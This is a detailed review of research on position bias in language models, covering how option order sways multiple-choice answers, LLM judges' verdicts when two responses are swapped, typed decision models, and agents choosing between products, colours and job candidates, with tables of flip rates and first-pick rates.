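Two models answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions whose correct answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. Llama-30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%. GPT-3.5-turbo chose C most often, at 32.3%, and D least often, at 19.6%.

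The frequency of letters in the training text may be part of the explanation, but not all of it. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* gives the example that "A" may appear more often in English than "D". But Zheng, Zhou and colleagues found no consistent pattern among Llama models of different sizes, even though the models were trained on the same data. The researchers suspected that the data, model size and training settings interact, but did not test this.

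These results come from 2023 models. For the open models, the researchers compared the probabilities of the answer letters instead of having the model write a reply. *Look at the Text* (2024) argued that these probabilities may be less robust than written answers, and that instruction-tuned models are more robust than the earlier tests implied. *ABCD* (2026) found that uniform labels give more stable results than mixed ones, and suggested that symbols carry their own associations. It also identified a separate source of bias in the worked examples that often precede a question, because their correct answers may favour certain letters.

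### Why models lean in different directions

If the architecture alone determined the bias, changing the wording around a question should make little difference. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, tested several models by placing the right answer to every question at A, then at B, C and D. They measured the gap in accuracy between the best and worst positions. This gap includes any effect of the labels.

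Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, had a gap of 15.3 points when it answered directly, 56.9 when the prompt included five examples with answers, and 5.1 when the prompt instead asked it to think step by step. For DeepSeek-V3.2, a far larger model, the examples increased the gap from 1.6 points to 10.1. With step-by-step prompts, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese. Each model kept the same layers, mask and position encoding throughout, so these cannot explain the changes by themselves.

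The effect of model size is also hard to explain with a simple theory based on depth. Larger models usually have more layers, which should strengthen the influence of early text. Yet the accuracy gap, averaged over four kinds of prompt, was 20.7 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 3.8 for Qwen3-32B. But this gap does not measure d directly. A model that is surer of the right answer has a larger D, so fewer of its answers depend on position even if d stays the same. Step-by-step reasoning might work the same way. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that more accurate judges flip less often, but calls this an association rather than a mechanism.

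Training can change the direction of the bias. *Writing-Zero* (2025) describes a judge that favoured the second of two responses after an initial round of fine-tuning, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured the first response 60% of the time. Further training by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, brought the fine-tuned judge's average close to an even split without changing its architecture. *One Bias After Another* (2026) also finds position bias in reward models, which score responses during the training of other models, and warns that they could pass the bias on to those models.

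It is less clear which stage of training matters most. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) gave different base models the same instruction tuning and found that they mostly kept the cognitive biases they started with. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) found that later training made the internal signal for some biases three to five times stronger. Neither study settles the question for option order, because the first covered cognitive biases in general and the second covered cues such as a suggested answer.

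### Predicting a flip from one order

It may be possible to predict a flip without knowing its cause. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) tried to predict from a single order whether swapping two answers would change the verdict. They used four small open models as judges: Llama-3.1-8B and three versions of Qwen3. Each judge wrote brief reasoning, stated its confidence from 0 to 100 and then gave its verdict.

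The researchers recorded the residual stream, the running vector that each layer adds to, just before the model gave its verdict. They recorded it a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the model, and at the second-to-last layer. A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the numbers in this vector, then estimated the chance that swapping the order would flip the verdict. The probe received no input from the swapped prompt, which the researchers used only to determine whether the verdict had flipped.

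The comparison predictor combined simpler information from the same prompt: the judge's stated confidence, the difference between its scores for the two verdicts, the difference in length between the answers, and which answer won. The researchers compared the methods by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen pair that flips gets a higher risk score than one that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

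| Judge | Pairs that flipped | Simple predictors | Probe | Simple predictors, same initial choice | Probe, same initial choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.4% | 0.578 | 0.640 | 0.527 | 0.635 |
| Qwen3-4B | 31.5% | 0.668 | 0.762 | 0.620 | 0.744 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.3% | 0.776 | 0.850 | 0.660 | 0.785 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.3% | 0.508 | 0.621 | 0.490 | 0.614 |

These results cover 534 pairs from JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. The last two columns compare only pairs on which the judge initially chose the same position, because that choice can help predict what happens after a swap. If a judge that leans towards the first position picks the second answer, it probably has a real preference for that answer and will choose it again after the swap. Part of the probe's success with Qwen3-8B came from this information, but most of it remained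 in the restricted comparison.

Probes trained on JudgeBench also worked on MT-Bench, a different set of answers, with AUROCs from 0.685 to 0.853. For Llama and the smallest Qwen, though, the probe's ranking on JudgeBench was only moderately better than chance. Rerun noise is unlikely to explain the changed verdicts, because repeating the original prompt changed none of 100 verdicts for any judge, while swapping the answers changed 19 to 47.

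The simple predictors' poor performance is also evidence about how order affects the judge. If the position effect d were positive and the same for every pair, the log-odds would be L₁ = D + d in the original order and L₁ − 2d after the swap, so the verdict would flip exactly when L₁ was between 0 and 2d. The difference between the verdict scores would then predict every flip. The combined predictor used this difference but did much worse. Either the position effect varies from pair to pair, or the scores no longer reflect L₁ once the judge has written its reasoning. The reasoning may depend on the order and commit the judge to an answer before the verdict.

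### From prediction to cause

A probe that predicts flips does not show what causes them. Verdicts flip most easily when two answers are nearly tied, so a probe could succeed by detecting near ties without picking up anything about position. This could have happened in the study by Shaik and colleagues, where the judges' initial verdicts matched the known better answer on 60% to 69% of the pairs that didn't flip but only 47% to 51% of those that did. That gap suggests that the flips were concentrated among hard pairs. The researchers claim only that the activations predict flips.

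Finding a cause requires changing something inside the model and seeing whether the verdict changes. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) did this with 41 open judges in *Opening LLM Judges*. When they switched off the attention heads most involved in position bias, their measure of the bias fell by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% when they switched off random heads. Switching off heads selected on one benchmark reduced the bias on others by 51%. This is much stronger evidence than a prediction, because the comparison with random heads rules out that any damage to the model would have had the same effect.

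Length bias takes a different form. Mukherjee and Sitaram found a direction in the residual stream that corresponds to answer length. Removing it changed their measure of length bias from 0.41 to −0.11, a slight overcorrection, but did not make the judges agree with people more often.

They also found that direct logit attribution, a common method that estimates how much each component adds directly to the final verdict, can point to the wrong part of a model. Its ranking of components had a correlation of only 0.31 with the ranking they obtained by switching components off. The method misses effects that travel through later components, which accounted for about 82% of the biased effect. A standard method of reading the verdict from the activations can also mislead about timing. In a typical judge, it succeeded only at 91% of the way through the layers, although editing the activations could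 change the verdict from 58%.

In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied judges that score one answer at a time and are swayed by cues such as a claim that most reviewers liked the answer. Adding a particular direction to the judge's activations reproduced the biased scores on answers without these cues, and subtracting it restored normal scores on answers with them. Random directions of the same size had about a tenth of the effect. They tested seven biases, but not option order. Even for those seven, they claim only that adding or subtracting the direction is enough to change the scores, because the judge may normally arrive at a biased score in another way.

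The same caution applies to the attention heads. Mukherjee and Sitaram distinguish between information that a probe can read, components that change the verdict when edited, and information that the judge used. They claim evidence only for the first two. Switching off the heads left about half or more of the position bias in place, and it cannot explain why training made one judge lean towards the first answer and another towards the second.

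## Experiments that swap the answers shown to an LLM judge

Tests in 2026 that swapped the order of two answers to see whether the judge's verdict changed gave conflicting results. Lukassen and colleagues concluded that position bias had almost disappeared from current LLM judges, while Lech Mazur found in a benchmark that the typical model changed its choice on about four in ten pairs. The two tests used different pairs and measures. In other studies, results for the same model on different material also differed, sometimes by a factor of ten, so the age of the models cannot fully explain the conflict.

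### The evidence that the bias has almost disappeared

Lukassen and colleagues used 439 questions from five public datasets, on topics from code to role play. Each came with a preferred answer and a rejected one. For example, when asked how far it is from Paris, the assistant explains in the preferred answer that an AI has no physical location, while in the rejected one it only says that it isn't sure.

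The prompt told each judge not to let the order influence its decision, asked for a short explanation, and required a choice between A and B. Two of the judges date from 2024 and five from 2026.

| Judge | Verdicts changed by swapping | Verdicts changed on repetition | Excess (95% interval) | Gain from moving to second place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2024) | 41% | 4% | 37 (32 to 42) | −39 |
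| GPT-4o (2024) | 26% | 5% | 21 (17 to 25) | −22.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 5% | 2% | 3 (1 to 5) | −1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 7% | 4% | 3 (1 to 6) | +0.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4% | 3% | 1 (−1 to 3) | −1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 15% | 9% | 6 (2 to 10) | −7 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 15% | 9% | 6 (2 to 9) | −0.5 |

The excess (swapping minus repetition) is in percentage points. The last column shows how many points an answer's share of wins rises when it moves from first to second position, averaged over the better and the worse answers. The two older judges strongly favoured the first answer, but among the newer judges, only Qwen had an average preference of more than one point.

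The study counts a judge as biased only if the interval for its excess lies wholly above 5 points. None of the 2026 judges met that condition, but the true excess could still be above 5 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, Qwen and Claude Haiku 5.5, whose intervals extend past that threshold. The order effect was statistically significant for every 2026 judge except Gemini. "Almost disappeared" is a fair description of the bias in GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini, but the evidence for the other three is less clear.

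Rerun noise could also hide part of the effect, since Qwen and Haiku changed 9% of their verdicts when the prompt stayed the same. The correction described earlier would raise their excess from 6 points to about 7. Random changes should roughly cancel out in the last column, so it rules out a strong average preference for either position.

The 2026 judges chose the preferred answer in only 72% to 80% of cases, and other changes to the prompt often altered their verdicts, so the better answer doesn't seem to have been too obvious for order to matter. On 150 of the same questions, adding an invented citation to the better answer produced an excess of 26 to 35 points. A citation may influence judges much more than order does, though, so these results don't exclude a small position bias that decides only near ties.

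### Typed decision models

The same study tested eight typed decision models, a new alternative to LLM judges. A user sends such a model some material, a question and a fixed list of answers, and it returns a probability for every answer in a single pass. TypeSafe introduced one of the first such models, Jev, in September 2026.

Most typed decision models are ordinary LLMs fine-tuned for this purpose. Perplexity Decider, for example, is Qwen3.8-27B with its text output component replaced by one that outputs probabilities. These models make attractive baselines because they are cheap and rarely change their answers when a question is repeated. The median 2026 LLM judge cost 37 times as much per verdict, mainly because it had to write an explanation.

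| Typed decision model | Verdicts changed by swapping | Verdicts changed on repetition | Excess (95% interval) | Gain from moving to second place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 10% | 2% | 8 (6 to 11) | +5.5 |
| Perplexity Decider | 8% | 0% | 8 (5 to 10) | 0 |
| D1 | 13% | 0% | 12 (9 to 16) | −9.5 |
| Clef | 14% | 0% | 14 (11 to 17) | +8 |
| Solar Decide | 24% | 10% | 15 (11 to 20) | −15.5 |
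| Kev 4B | 19% | 0% | 19 (15 to 23) | +11.5 |
| Clef Flash | 19% | 0% | 19 (16 to 23) | +13 |
| Tev1 4B | 24% | 0% | 24 (20 to 29) | +18 |

All eight judges met the study's condition for a bias, although they received the same instruction to ignore the order. Five favoured the second answer and two the first. Perplexity Decider had no average preference, but swapping the answers still changed 8% of its verdicts. It favoured the first answer in some pairs and the second in about as many others, so its first-pick rate alone would not have shown the effect.

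These models are not necessarily more sensitive to order than the LLMs they come from. Clef, which is also built on Qwen3.8-27B, has an excess of 14 points compared with Qwen's 6, but swapping the answers changed about the same share of verdicts for both, 13.9% for Clef and 14.8% for Qwen. The excess differs because Qwen also changes many verdicts when a comparison is simply repeated, while Clef changes almost none. Replacing Qwen with Clef would make the verdicts more repeatable but no less dependent on order. Lukassen and colleagues could not determine whether the bias depends on the fine-tuning, the form of the request, the lack of an explanation or the way the model returns its verdict.

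Another version of the experiment put the question and each answer in separate labelled fields instead of one block of text. This removed Solar Decide's average preference for the first answer, but swapping the answers still changed 25% of its verdicts. For Clef Flash, the share of verdicts changed by swapping rose from 19% to 27%.

Because these models report probabilities, researchers can check whether order mainly affects close decisions. Across nine of the study's tests, including the swap, the models changed 30% of the verdicts they had given with a probability below 0.6 and 3% of those above 0.9. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), which Lukassen and colleagues cite, looked at order alone. Swapping the answers reversed 46% of Jev's verdicts below 0.6 but only 3 of 1,293 at 0.9 or above.

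A probability of 0.9 corresponds to log-odds of 2.2. In the log-odds model, swapping the answers changes the log-odds by 2d, so it can reverse a verdict with that probability only if d is greater than 1.1 in absolute value. The very small number of reversals suggests that Jev's position bias is rarely that large when Jev is confident.

Swapping the answers is therefore unlikely to change a confident verdict, but it may still change the probability. For the median model, on roughly a fifth of prompts, the swap moved the probability by more than 0.10 without changing the verdict. A researcher who uses these probabilities as a baseline would record different scores for the same pair depending on the order of the answers.

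### Tests that still find a strong bias

In Mazur's 2026 benchmark, models choose between lightly edited versions of the same story. Across 36 models, the version shown first was chosen 64.3% of the time on average. The median rate at which models changed their choice when the order was swapped was 41.3%, excluding ties, compared with 45% in an April version.

Rerun noise may account for part of the flip rate, but it doesn't explain a first-pick rate of 64.3%, which indicates a real preference for the story shown first. If the judge always gave the same answer to the same prompt, these two rates would mean that it chose the story shown first in both orders for about 35% of pairs, the story shown second in both orders for about 6%, and the same story regardless of order for the other 59%.

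*BayesJudge* found an even stronger bias in the opposite direction. It tested three judges on 1,000 pairs of news summaries at temperature zero. Whichever order the summaries were shown in, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second one for 794 pairs and the first one for only one pair. For another 113 pairs, it called a tie in one order and chose a summary in the other.

The other two judges depended less on order. GPT-4o-mini chose the summary shown second both times in 273 pairs and the one shown first both times in 27. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the numbers were 68 and 38. On the scale used earlier, the estimated position bias d was −4.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5, −1.1 for GPT-4o-mini and −0.2 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. At these values, ignoring ties, the judges would choose the first of two equally good summaries about 1%, 24% and 45% of the time.

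A bias as strong as Haiku's would make a judge's scores almost useless as a baseline if the researcher showed the answers in only one order. DeepSeek did not show a strong bias with the same prompt and the same pairs, so neither the prompt nor the pairs can be enough to produce one in every model.

Order effects also appear in tasks that have a right answer. *Tampered ML* found them in capable models that had to distinguish an original research design from a flawed copy. In such a task, a model that reverses its choice when the order is swapped is wrong in at least one order.

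### Twenty-one judges on one benchmark

The largest comparison falls between these extremes. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers with verdicts from human experts. The judges ran at temperature zero and saw each pair of answers in both orders. The researchers measured position bias as how far the share of first-answer picks was from one half, so a judge that chose the first answer 60% or 40% of the time would have a bias of 0.10.

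The results ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Doubling each result gives the average change in an answer's chance of winning when it switches position. The change is less than half a percentage point for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 38 percentage points for Qwen 3 8B, which is about the same as for GPT-3.5 Turbo in the previous study.

Grouping the published results by the year of each model's release gives some support to the claim that the bias is shrinking:

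| Release year | Number of judges | Median distance from one half | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4 | 0.052 | 0.045 to 0.058 |
| 2025 | 9 | 0.050 | 0.002 to 0.192 |
| 2026 | 8 | 0.018 | 0.004 to 0.083 |

The typical 2026 judge had about a third of the bias of the typical 2024 judge. But GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, had a bias of 0.083, higher than any of the four 2024 models. Bias also varied greatly among models from the same company. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a bias of 0.125, although Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost none. Testing a judge is therefore more reliable than assuming it has little bias because it is recent or comes from a well-known developer.

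This measure could give a nearly perfect score to a model like Perplexity Decider, whose opposite preferences cancel out. It can also count ties as position bias. If an unbiased judge declares a tie in 10% of comparisons and picks each position in 45%, its first-pick rate is 0.05 below one half unless the calculation leaves out ties. Small differences between judges on this measure may therefore mean little.

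### The same model in different tests

Three models appear in more than one of these studies, which allows comparisons of results for the same model. The table converts the results to the distance between the first-pick rate and one half. The figures for news summaries are minimums because *BayesJudge* does not give every count needed for an exact value.

| Judge | Answers to user questions (Lukassen and colleagues) | MT-Bench (Norman and colleagues) | News summaries (*BayesJudge*) |
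|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.11 | 0.045 | not tested |
| GPT-4o-mini | not tested | 0.047 | at least 0.12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | not tested | 0.041 | at least 0.39 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 appears to have average position bias on MT-Bench and extreme position bias on news summaries. Researchers who tested only this model could have concluded from MT-Bench that position bias was a minor problem, or from the news summaries that it decided most verdicts. The effects for the two OpenAI models differ by a factor of at least two.

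These comparisons show that a position bias measured on one set of answers may not apply to another. A researcher who uses Claude Haiku 4.5 as a baseline for a shopping agent, for instance, could not assume that either figure applies to products. The comparisons don't identify the cause of the difference, because the material, the prompt and the treatment of ties may all have changed together.

### How close the pairs are

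The best-supported explanation is that order matters more when two answers are close in quality. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) found that position bias depended strongly on the difference in quality between the answers and only weakly on the length of the prompt.

The results for typed decision models fit this explanation, since they reversed far more of their close decisions than their confident ones. Across all the cues Lukassen and colleagues tested, pairs of answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo also produced the most reversals, while pairs that set tested code against code from open models produced the fewest, at 0.40 times the odds. The relative length of the answers made no clear difference. These are associations, since the researchers did not edit the answers to make some pairs closer.

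If some pairs are close for every judge, swapping the answers should change different judges' verdicts on the same pairs, and to some extent it does. When swapping changed one typed decision model's verdict on a pair, it changed another's 32% of the time, compared with 14% when the first model's verdict stayed the same. For two 2026 LLM judges, the figures were 14% and 9%. Weaker overlap is expected for the LLM judges because many of their changes are rerun noise.

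This might explain the disagreement between Mazur and Lukassen and colleagues, because two lightly edited versions of a story are likely to be closer than a preferred and a rejected answer. Suppose a judge has the same position bias for every pair and its preferences follow a bell curve centred on zero. At temperature zero, swapping the answers reverses its verdict whenever its preference is smaller in magnitude than the bias. The judge reverses 42% of its verdicts if the standard deviation of its preferences is 1.8 times the bias, and 5% if it is 16 times the bias.

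The same judge could therefore produce both results, but only if preferences varied about nine times as much in one set of pairs as in the other. That may be true of edited stories and ordinary answers, but nobody has tested the same judges on both. Good evidence shows that pair difficulty affects position bias, but its role in this disagreement remains a conjecture.

It also complicates the claim that newer models have less position bias. A more capable judge may reverse fewer verdicts because its D is larger, not because its d is smaller. In the tests by Lukassen and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the preferred answer 56% of the time and GPT-4o 65%, compared with 72% to 80% for the 2026 judges. This improvement could explain part of the fall in the excess.

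Norman and colleagues also tested their judges on JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is objectively correct. Judges that chose the correct answer more often tended to have less position bias on MT-Bench, with a rank correlation of about 0.6 across the 21 models. Agreement with the human verdicts on MT-Bench itself was a much weaker predictor, at about 0.15, perhaps because the judges' scores there were so similar.

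This correlation supports the idea that capable judges depend less on order, but it doesn't separate D from d. Causation could also run the other way, because choosing by position lowers a judge's JudgeBench score. A better test would sample each judge many times in both orders and estimate its preference and position bias separately, for pairs with small and large differences in quality. If d were unchanged, a judge that seemed unbiased on ordinary answers would still show bias on sufficiently close ones.

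How much these reversals matter depends on what the researcher wants to know. Lukassen and colleagues cite Brocai and Becker's *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) to argue that close pairs contribute little to a ranking of systems. An unreliable verdict on such a pair may therefore do little harm to the ranking. But when the verdicts are compared with an agent's individual choices, every reversal affects the comparison, and agents often face close pairs, such as similar products or replies.

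### Ties, instructions and reasoning

The same judge can have different reported flip rates depending on how ties are counted. Suppose a judge calls half of all pairs a tie in both orders and reverses its choice on 41% of the rest. Its flip rate is 41% of decisive pairs but about 20% of all pairs. Mazur's figure uses decisive pairs, while Lukassen and colleagues did not let the judges declare a tie, so the two percentages have different denominators.

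*BayesJudge* let Claude Haiku 4.5 declare a tie, but the model still chose the second summary in both orders almost 80% of the time. A tie option may reduce the bias in other judges, but testing this would require the same judge to evaluate the same pairs with and without the option.

The prompts also differed in that Lukassen and colleagues told every judge to ignore the order of the answers, while the prompt in *BayesJudge* did not mention order. The instruction was clearly not enough to prevent position bias in the typed decision models and the two 2024 judges. The 2026 LLM judges might follow it more reliably, which would explain some of their improvement, but Lukassen and colleagues did not test them without it.

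The studies also differed in how much the judges wrote. Judges in *BayesJudge* had to answer with a single letter, while the LLM judges in the study by Lukassen and colleagues first wrote an explanation, usually 90 to 540 tokens long. Writing an explanation could help a judge find a real difference between two answers before choosing one.

The multiple-choice tests described earlier offer some support. Step-by-step prompts reduced the order effect in a small Qwen model, but GPT-5.2 still showed a large one in Chinese. The evidence from judges is mixed. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash used a low level of hidden reasoning and had excesses of 3 points and 1 point, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 had an excess of only 3 points without hidden reasoning.

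Norman and colleagues predicted that three models designed to reason before answering would all have a position bias below 0.05. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro did, at 0.038. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 had biases of 0.083 and 0.094, among the highest in the study. Reasoning may reduce position bias in some judges, but it doesn't remove it from all of them.

A controlled experiment could separate most of these explanations. Claude Haiku 4.5 would be a good model to start with because its results differ so much between MT-Bench and the news summaries. A researcher could give it both sets of pairs and vary one part of the prompt at a time, first asking for an explanation, then adding the instruction to ignore order, then removing the tie option. If it still strongly preferred the second summary under every prompt, the summaries themselves would more likely be the cause.

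## Experiments that reorder the options shown to an agent

Researchers can test whether position affects a model's choice by reordering the options, even when nobody knows which candidate is best for a job or which headphones suit a buyer. The simplest experiments show all the options in one prompt and ask for a name or a single word, much like the prompts given to an LLM judge. In others, an agent opens web pages, looks through a grid of search results or receives offers from sellers, so the first option in a list may not be the first one the agent sees.

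### Good options and poor ones

Yin and colleagues tested whether order effects depend on how good the options are. They asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B to pick the stronger of two job candidates, or the better of two colours for a child's room. The options came in four tiers of quality. In the highest tier of colours, GPT-4o-mini chose between Aqua Mist and Soft Sky Blue, and in the lowest between Onyx and Obsidian. Within each tier, the researchers chose a pair in which the model didn't consistently prefer either option.

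The table shows how often each model picked the first option at temperature 1. Every pair appeared equally often in both orders, so a model without position bias would pick the first option about 50% of the time.

| Quality tier | GPT-4o-mini, colours | GPT-4o-mini, résumés | Claude 3 Haiku, colours | Claude 3 Haiku, résumés | Llama 3 8B, colours | Llama 3 8B, résumés |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
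| Highest | 98% | 100% | 73% | 63% | 72% | 82% |
| Second | 89% | 23% | 15% | 11% | 86% | 83% |
| Third | 31% | 3% | 20% | 1% | 60% | 8% |
| Lowest | 21% | 0% | 15% | 0% | 16% | 0% |

All three models favoured the first option in the highest tier and the second option in the lowest, for both colours and résumés, but they switched at different points. In the second tier, GPT-4o-mini already favoured the second résumé, while Llama still favoured the first.

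Averaging over the tiers would hide most of this variation. GPT-4o-mini's first-pick rate for colours was 98% in one tier and 21% in another, but its average of 60% looks like a mild bias. Correcting all its colour choices by the same amount would make the results for poor colours worse.

Each colour figure comes from one pair of colours shown 100 times, and the pairs differed between models, so some of the differences between tiers may be due to the colours used. The résumé figures are more reliable because each combines 192 comparisons across four professions.

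Yin and colleagues suggest that a model may compare each option with an implicit standard learned in training. Options above the standard would get a boost and options below it a penalty, which could help the first of two good options and hurt the first of two poor ones. They did not test this idea and acknowledge that it is hard to extend to three options.

With three résumés, GPT-4o-mini picked the middle one 82% to 92% of the time in the three lower tiers. It had also favoured the second résumé when there were two. The two-résumé prompt labelled the candidates "Candidate 1" and "Candidate 2", so the model may have favoured the number 2 rather than the second position. Llama behaved differently with three colours from the second tier. At temperature zero, it chose the first and the last equally often and never chose the middle one. A test with two options therefore can't predict which position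 a model will favour in a longer list.

The résumés also carried invented names, which let the researchers compare the effect of order with the effect of gender. GPT-4o-mini picked the candidate in its favoured position 93.6% of the time when both candidates had the same gender, and 92.8% of the time when a man and a woman competed. David Rozado's *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions* (2025) had also found order effects, along with a preference for women, when models chose between two candidates.

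Gender had more influence when the position bias was weak. For the best résumés, order seemed to hardly matter to Claude 3 Haiku, which picked the first candidate in 55% of mixed-gender pairs. It picked the first candidate 76% of the time when that was the woman and 34% when it was the man. Names could matter too. Claude 3 Haiku chose Christopher Taylor over Andrew Harris in 82 of 128 trials, although each name appeared on each résumé equally often.

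### Preferences hidden by order

At temperature zero, each of the three models chose the colour in the same position at least 98% of the time in every tier. Such choices could reflect either indifference or a preference too weak to overcome the position bias. Yin and colleagues therefore raised the temperature and repeated the question many times.

The method works because temperature divides a model's log-odds. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, while a temperature near zero makes them so large that the model almost always chooses an option it only slightly prefers. In the researchers' example from earlier, option a is worth 5, option b is worth 5.1 and being first adds 0.2, so whichever option comes first wins.

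Now suppose that random noise, uniform between −0.4 and 0.4, is added to the value of the first option. When a comes first, it starts 0.1 ahead of b, so it loses only if the noise is below −0.1 and wins 62.5% of the time. When b comes first, it starts 0.3 ahead and wins 87.5% of the time. Over both orders, b wins 62.5% of the trials and a wins 37.5%, which shows a fragile preference for b that did not appear at temperature zero.

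Yin and colleagues ran 600 trials for each pair and found a statistically significant preference in eight of the twelve colour tests and five of the twelve résumé tests. Most of the hidden colour preferences were small, with the favoured colour winning 54% to 56% of the time. The three clearest were 61% to 65%, and the strongest résumé preference was 66%.

Some of those preferences could be due to chance, because running twelve tests makes a false positive more likely. Under the strict Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by twelve, five of the eight colour preferences and four of the five résumé preferences remain significant. Some of the pairs that looked like ties may also involve weak preferences that the tests missed. If a model favoured one option 55% of the time, a test with 600 trials would fail to detect it about three times in ten.

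Claude 3 Haiku chose Pale Linen over Oyster in 64% of trials, and it picked whichever of the two came first only 20% of the time. Together, these figures imply that Pale Linen won about 34% of the time when it came first and 94% when it came second. In the log-odds model, that makes the preference D about 1.0 and the position bias d about −1.7. The bias is larger than the preference, so at temperature zero the second colour always wins. Without the bias, Pale Linen would have won about 74% of the time. These values are rough because the two figures come from samples of different sizes, but they show that a model can have a fairly clear preference and still appear to choose only by position.

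The three models are small and date from 2024. The researchers repeated the colour comparison with Claude Sonnet 4, a larger model from 2025, which picked the first colour 91% of the time in the highest tier and 16%, 4% and 2% of the time in the other three. The switch from favouring first place to favouring second is therefore not limited to small models. The researchers did not run the 600-trial test for hidden preferences on Claude Sonnet 4, and neither experiment included a 2026 model.

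### The price of first place

A first-pick rate shows how often order decides a choice, but not how much quality or money the buyer gives up as a result. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) measures that loss, although its main purpose is to find out how much a sales message, such as "Only a few left in stock", is worth to a seller when a language model does the shopping. The main experiment includes 113,472 choices by seven models between pairs of headphones or coffee makers.

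Each prompt showed two product cards, labelled "Left" and "Right", and asked the model which product it would recommend. The products in a pair had the same rating, number of ratings and specifications. One card usually carried a sales message, and its price rose in steps from 0% to 26% above the other card's. The researchers showed the product with the message first in exactly half of the trials.

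GPT-4o chose the first option in 56.3% of 14,976 headphone trials. This figure understates the bias on close pairs because it includes every price step, and a large price difference usually determined the choice. When the message had little effect, the rate was about 65%. Moving a product from second place to first therefore raised its chance of selection by an average of 13 percentage points overall and by about 30 points when the message had little effect.

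The price of first place is the premium at which the model chooses the more expensive of two otherwise identical products half the time when that product is listed first. To measure it, the researchers removed the messages, showed the model two identical products, and raised the price of one, looking only at trials in which the more expensive product came first. The model became less likely to choose that product as the price rose.

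| Model | Price of first place (95% interval) | Chose the more expensive product at +10%, both orders |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.0% (1.0 to 1.1) | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.2% (1.0 to 1.5) | 1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.9% (1.2 to 11.0) | 18% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.2% (1.4 to 6.2) | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.0% (8.8 to 21.0) | 35% |
| Nova Micro | over 80% | 44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | over 80% | 50% |

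For $130 headphones, first place is worth about $1.30 to a seller if the buyer uses GPT-4o and $18 if it's GPT-4o mini. If the buyer uses Nova Micro or Llama-3.1-8B, the seller in first place could charge an extra $104 and still win at least half the sales.

At equal prices, every model in the table almost always chose the first of the two identical products. The models differed mainly in how strongly they reacted to price, so the table does not show that GPT-4o mini has fourteen times as much position bias as GPT-4o. In the log-odds model, let d be the position bias and k the amount by which each extra 1% on the price lowers a product's log-odds. The advantage of first place disappears at a premium of d/k percent. If d = 2, that premium is 1% when k = 2 and 100% when k = 0.02. A high premium can therefore come from a strong position bias, a weak response to price, or both.

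Nova Micro hardly responded to price. When one of the two identical products cost 80% more, it still chose that product in 44% of trials. Llama-3.1-8B was similarly insensitive to price and picked the first option about 97% of the time across the experiments.

GPT-4o's figure of 1.0% is also less precise than its interval suggests. The model almost always chose the first product at equal prices and almost never chose the more expensive one at a 2% premium. The true crossing could be anywhere between 0% and 2%, but the researchers estimated it by drawing a straight line between the results at those two premiums, which puts it near the middle.

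Product order also changed the value of the sales messages. GPT-4o accepted a 7.1% premium for a product "Chosen by over 1,000 customers" when that product came first, but no premium when it came second. A stronger message, which mentioned 10,000 customers and called the product a best-seller, was worth 16.2% in first place and 10.1% in second. Someone who tested these messages in only one order would attribute part of the position effect to the wording.

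The effect was even larger when the researchers showed the two cards as a screenshot to a model that can read images. At equal prices, the model chose the first option every time. When the prices differed by 30%, it still chose the first option in 78% of trials, even though the cheaper product came first only half the time.

These results come from only six product pairs in each of two household electronics categories. Buecheler and colleagues warn that intervals based on six pairs may be too narrow. The experiment is also much simpler than real shopping, since the model never searches, reads a review or opens a page.

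### Agents that open product pages

The web-shop experiment described at the start adds some of these steps, because the agent had to visit two browser tabs and keep notes before buying. Cherep and colleagues tested 17 models on three sets of trials. The first used similar products with their original prices and ratings. The second used new pairs with identical ratings, and the third used those same pairs with identical prices as well.

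The table shows how many percentage points a product's chance of selection rose when the agent viewed it first. Negative numbers mean the agent favoured the product it viewed second. The last row gives the median size of the effect across all 17 models, regardless of direction.

| Model | Original products | Same rating | Same rating and price |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | +88.8 | +92.0 | +92.7 |
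| GPT-5 | +16.7 | −2.1 | −5.1 |
| o3 | +13.4 | −1.2 | −4.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2.0 | −10.5 | −47.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | −38.3 | −23.5 |
| GPT-4o | −10.0 | −26.5 | −39.5 |
| Median size, all 17 models | 10.0 | 18.6 | 27.0 |

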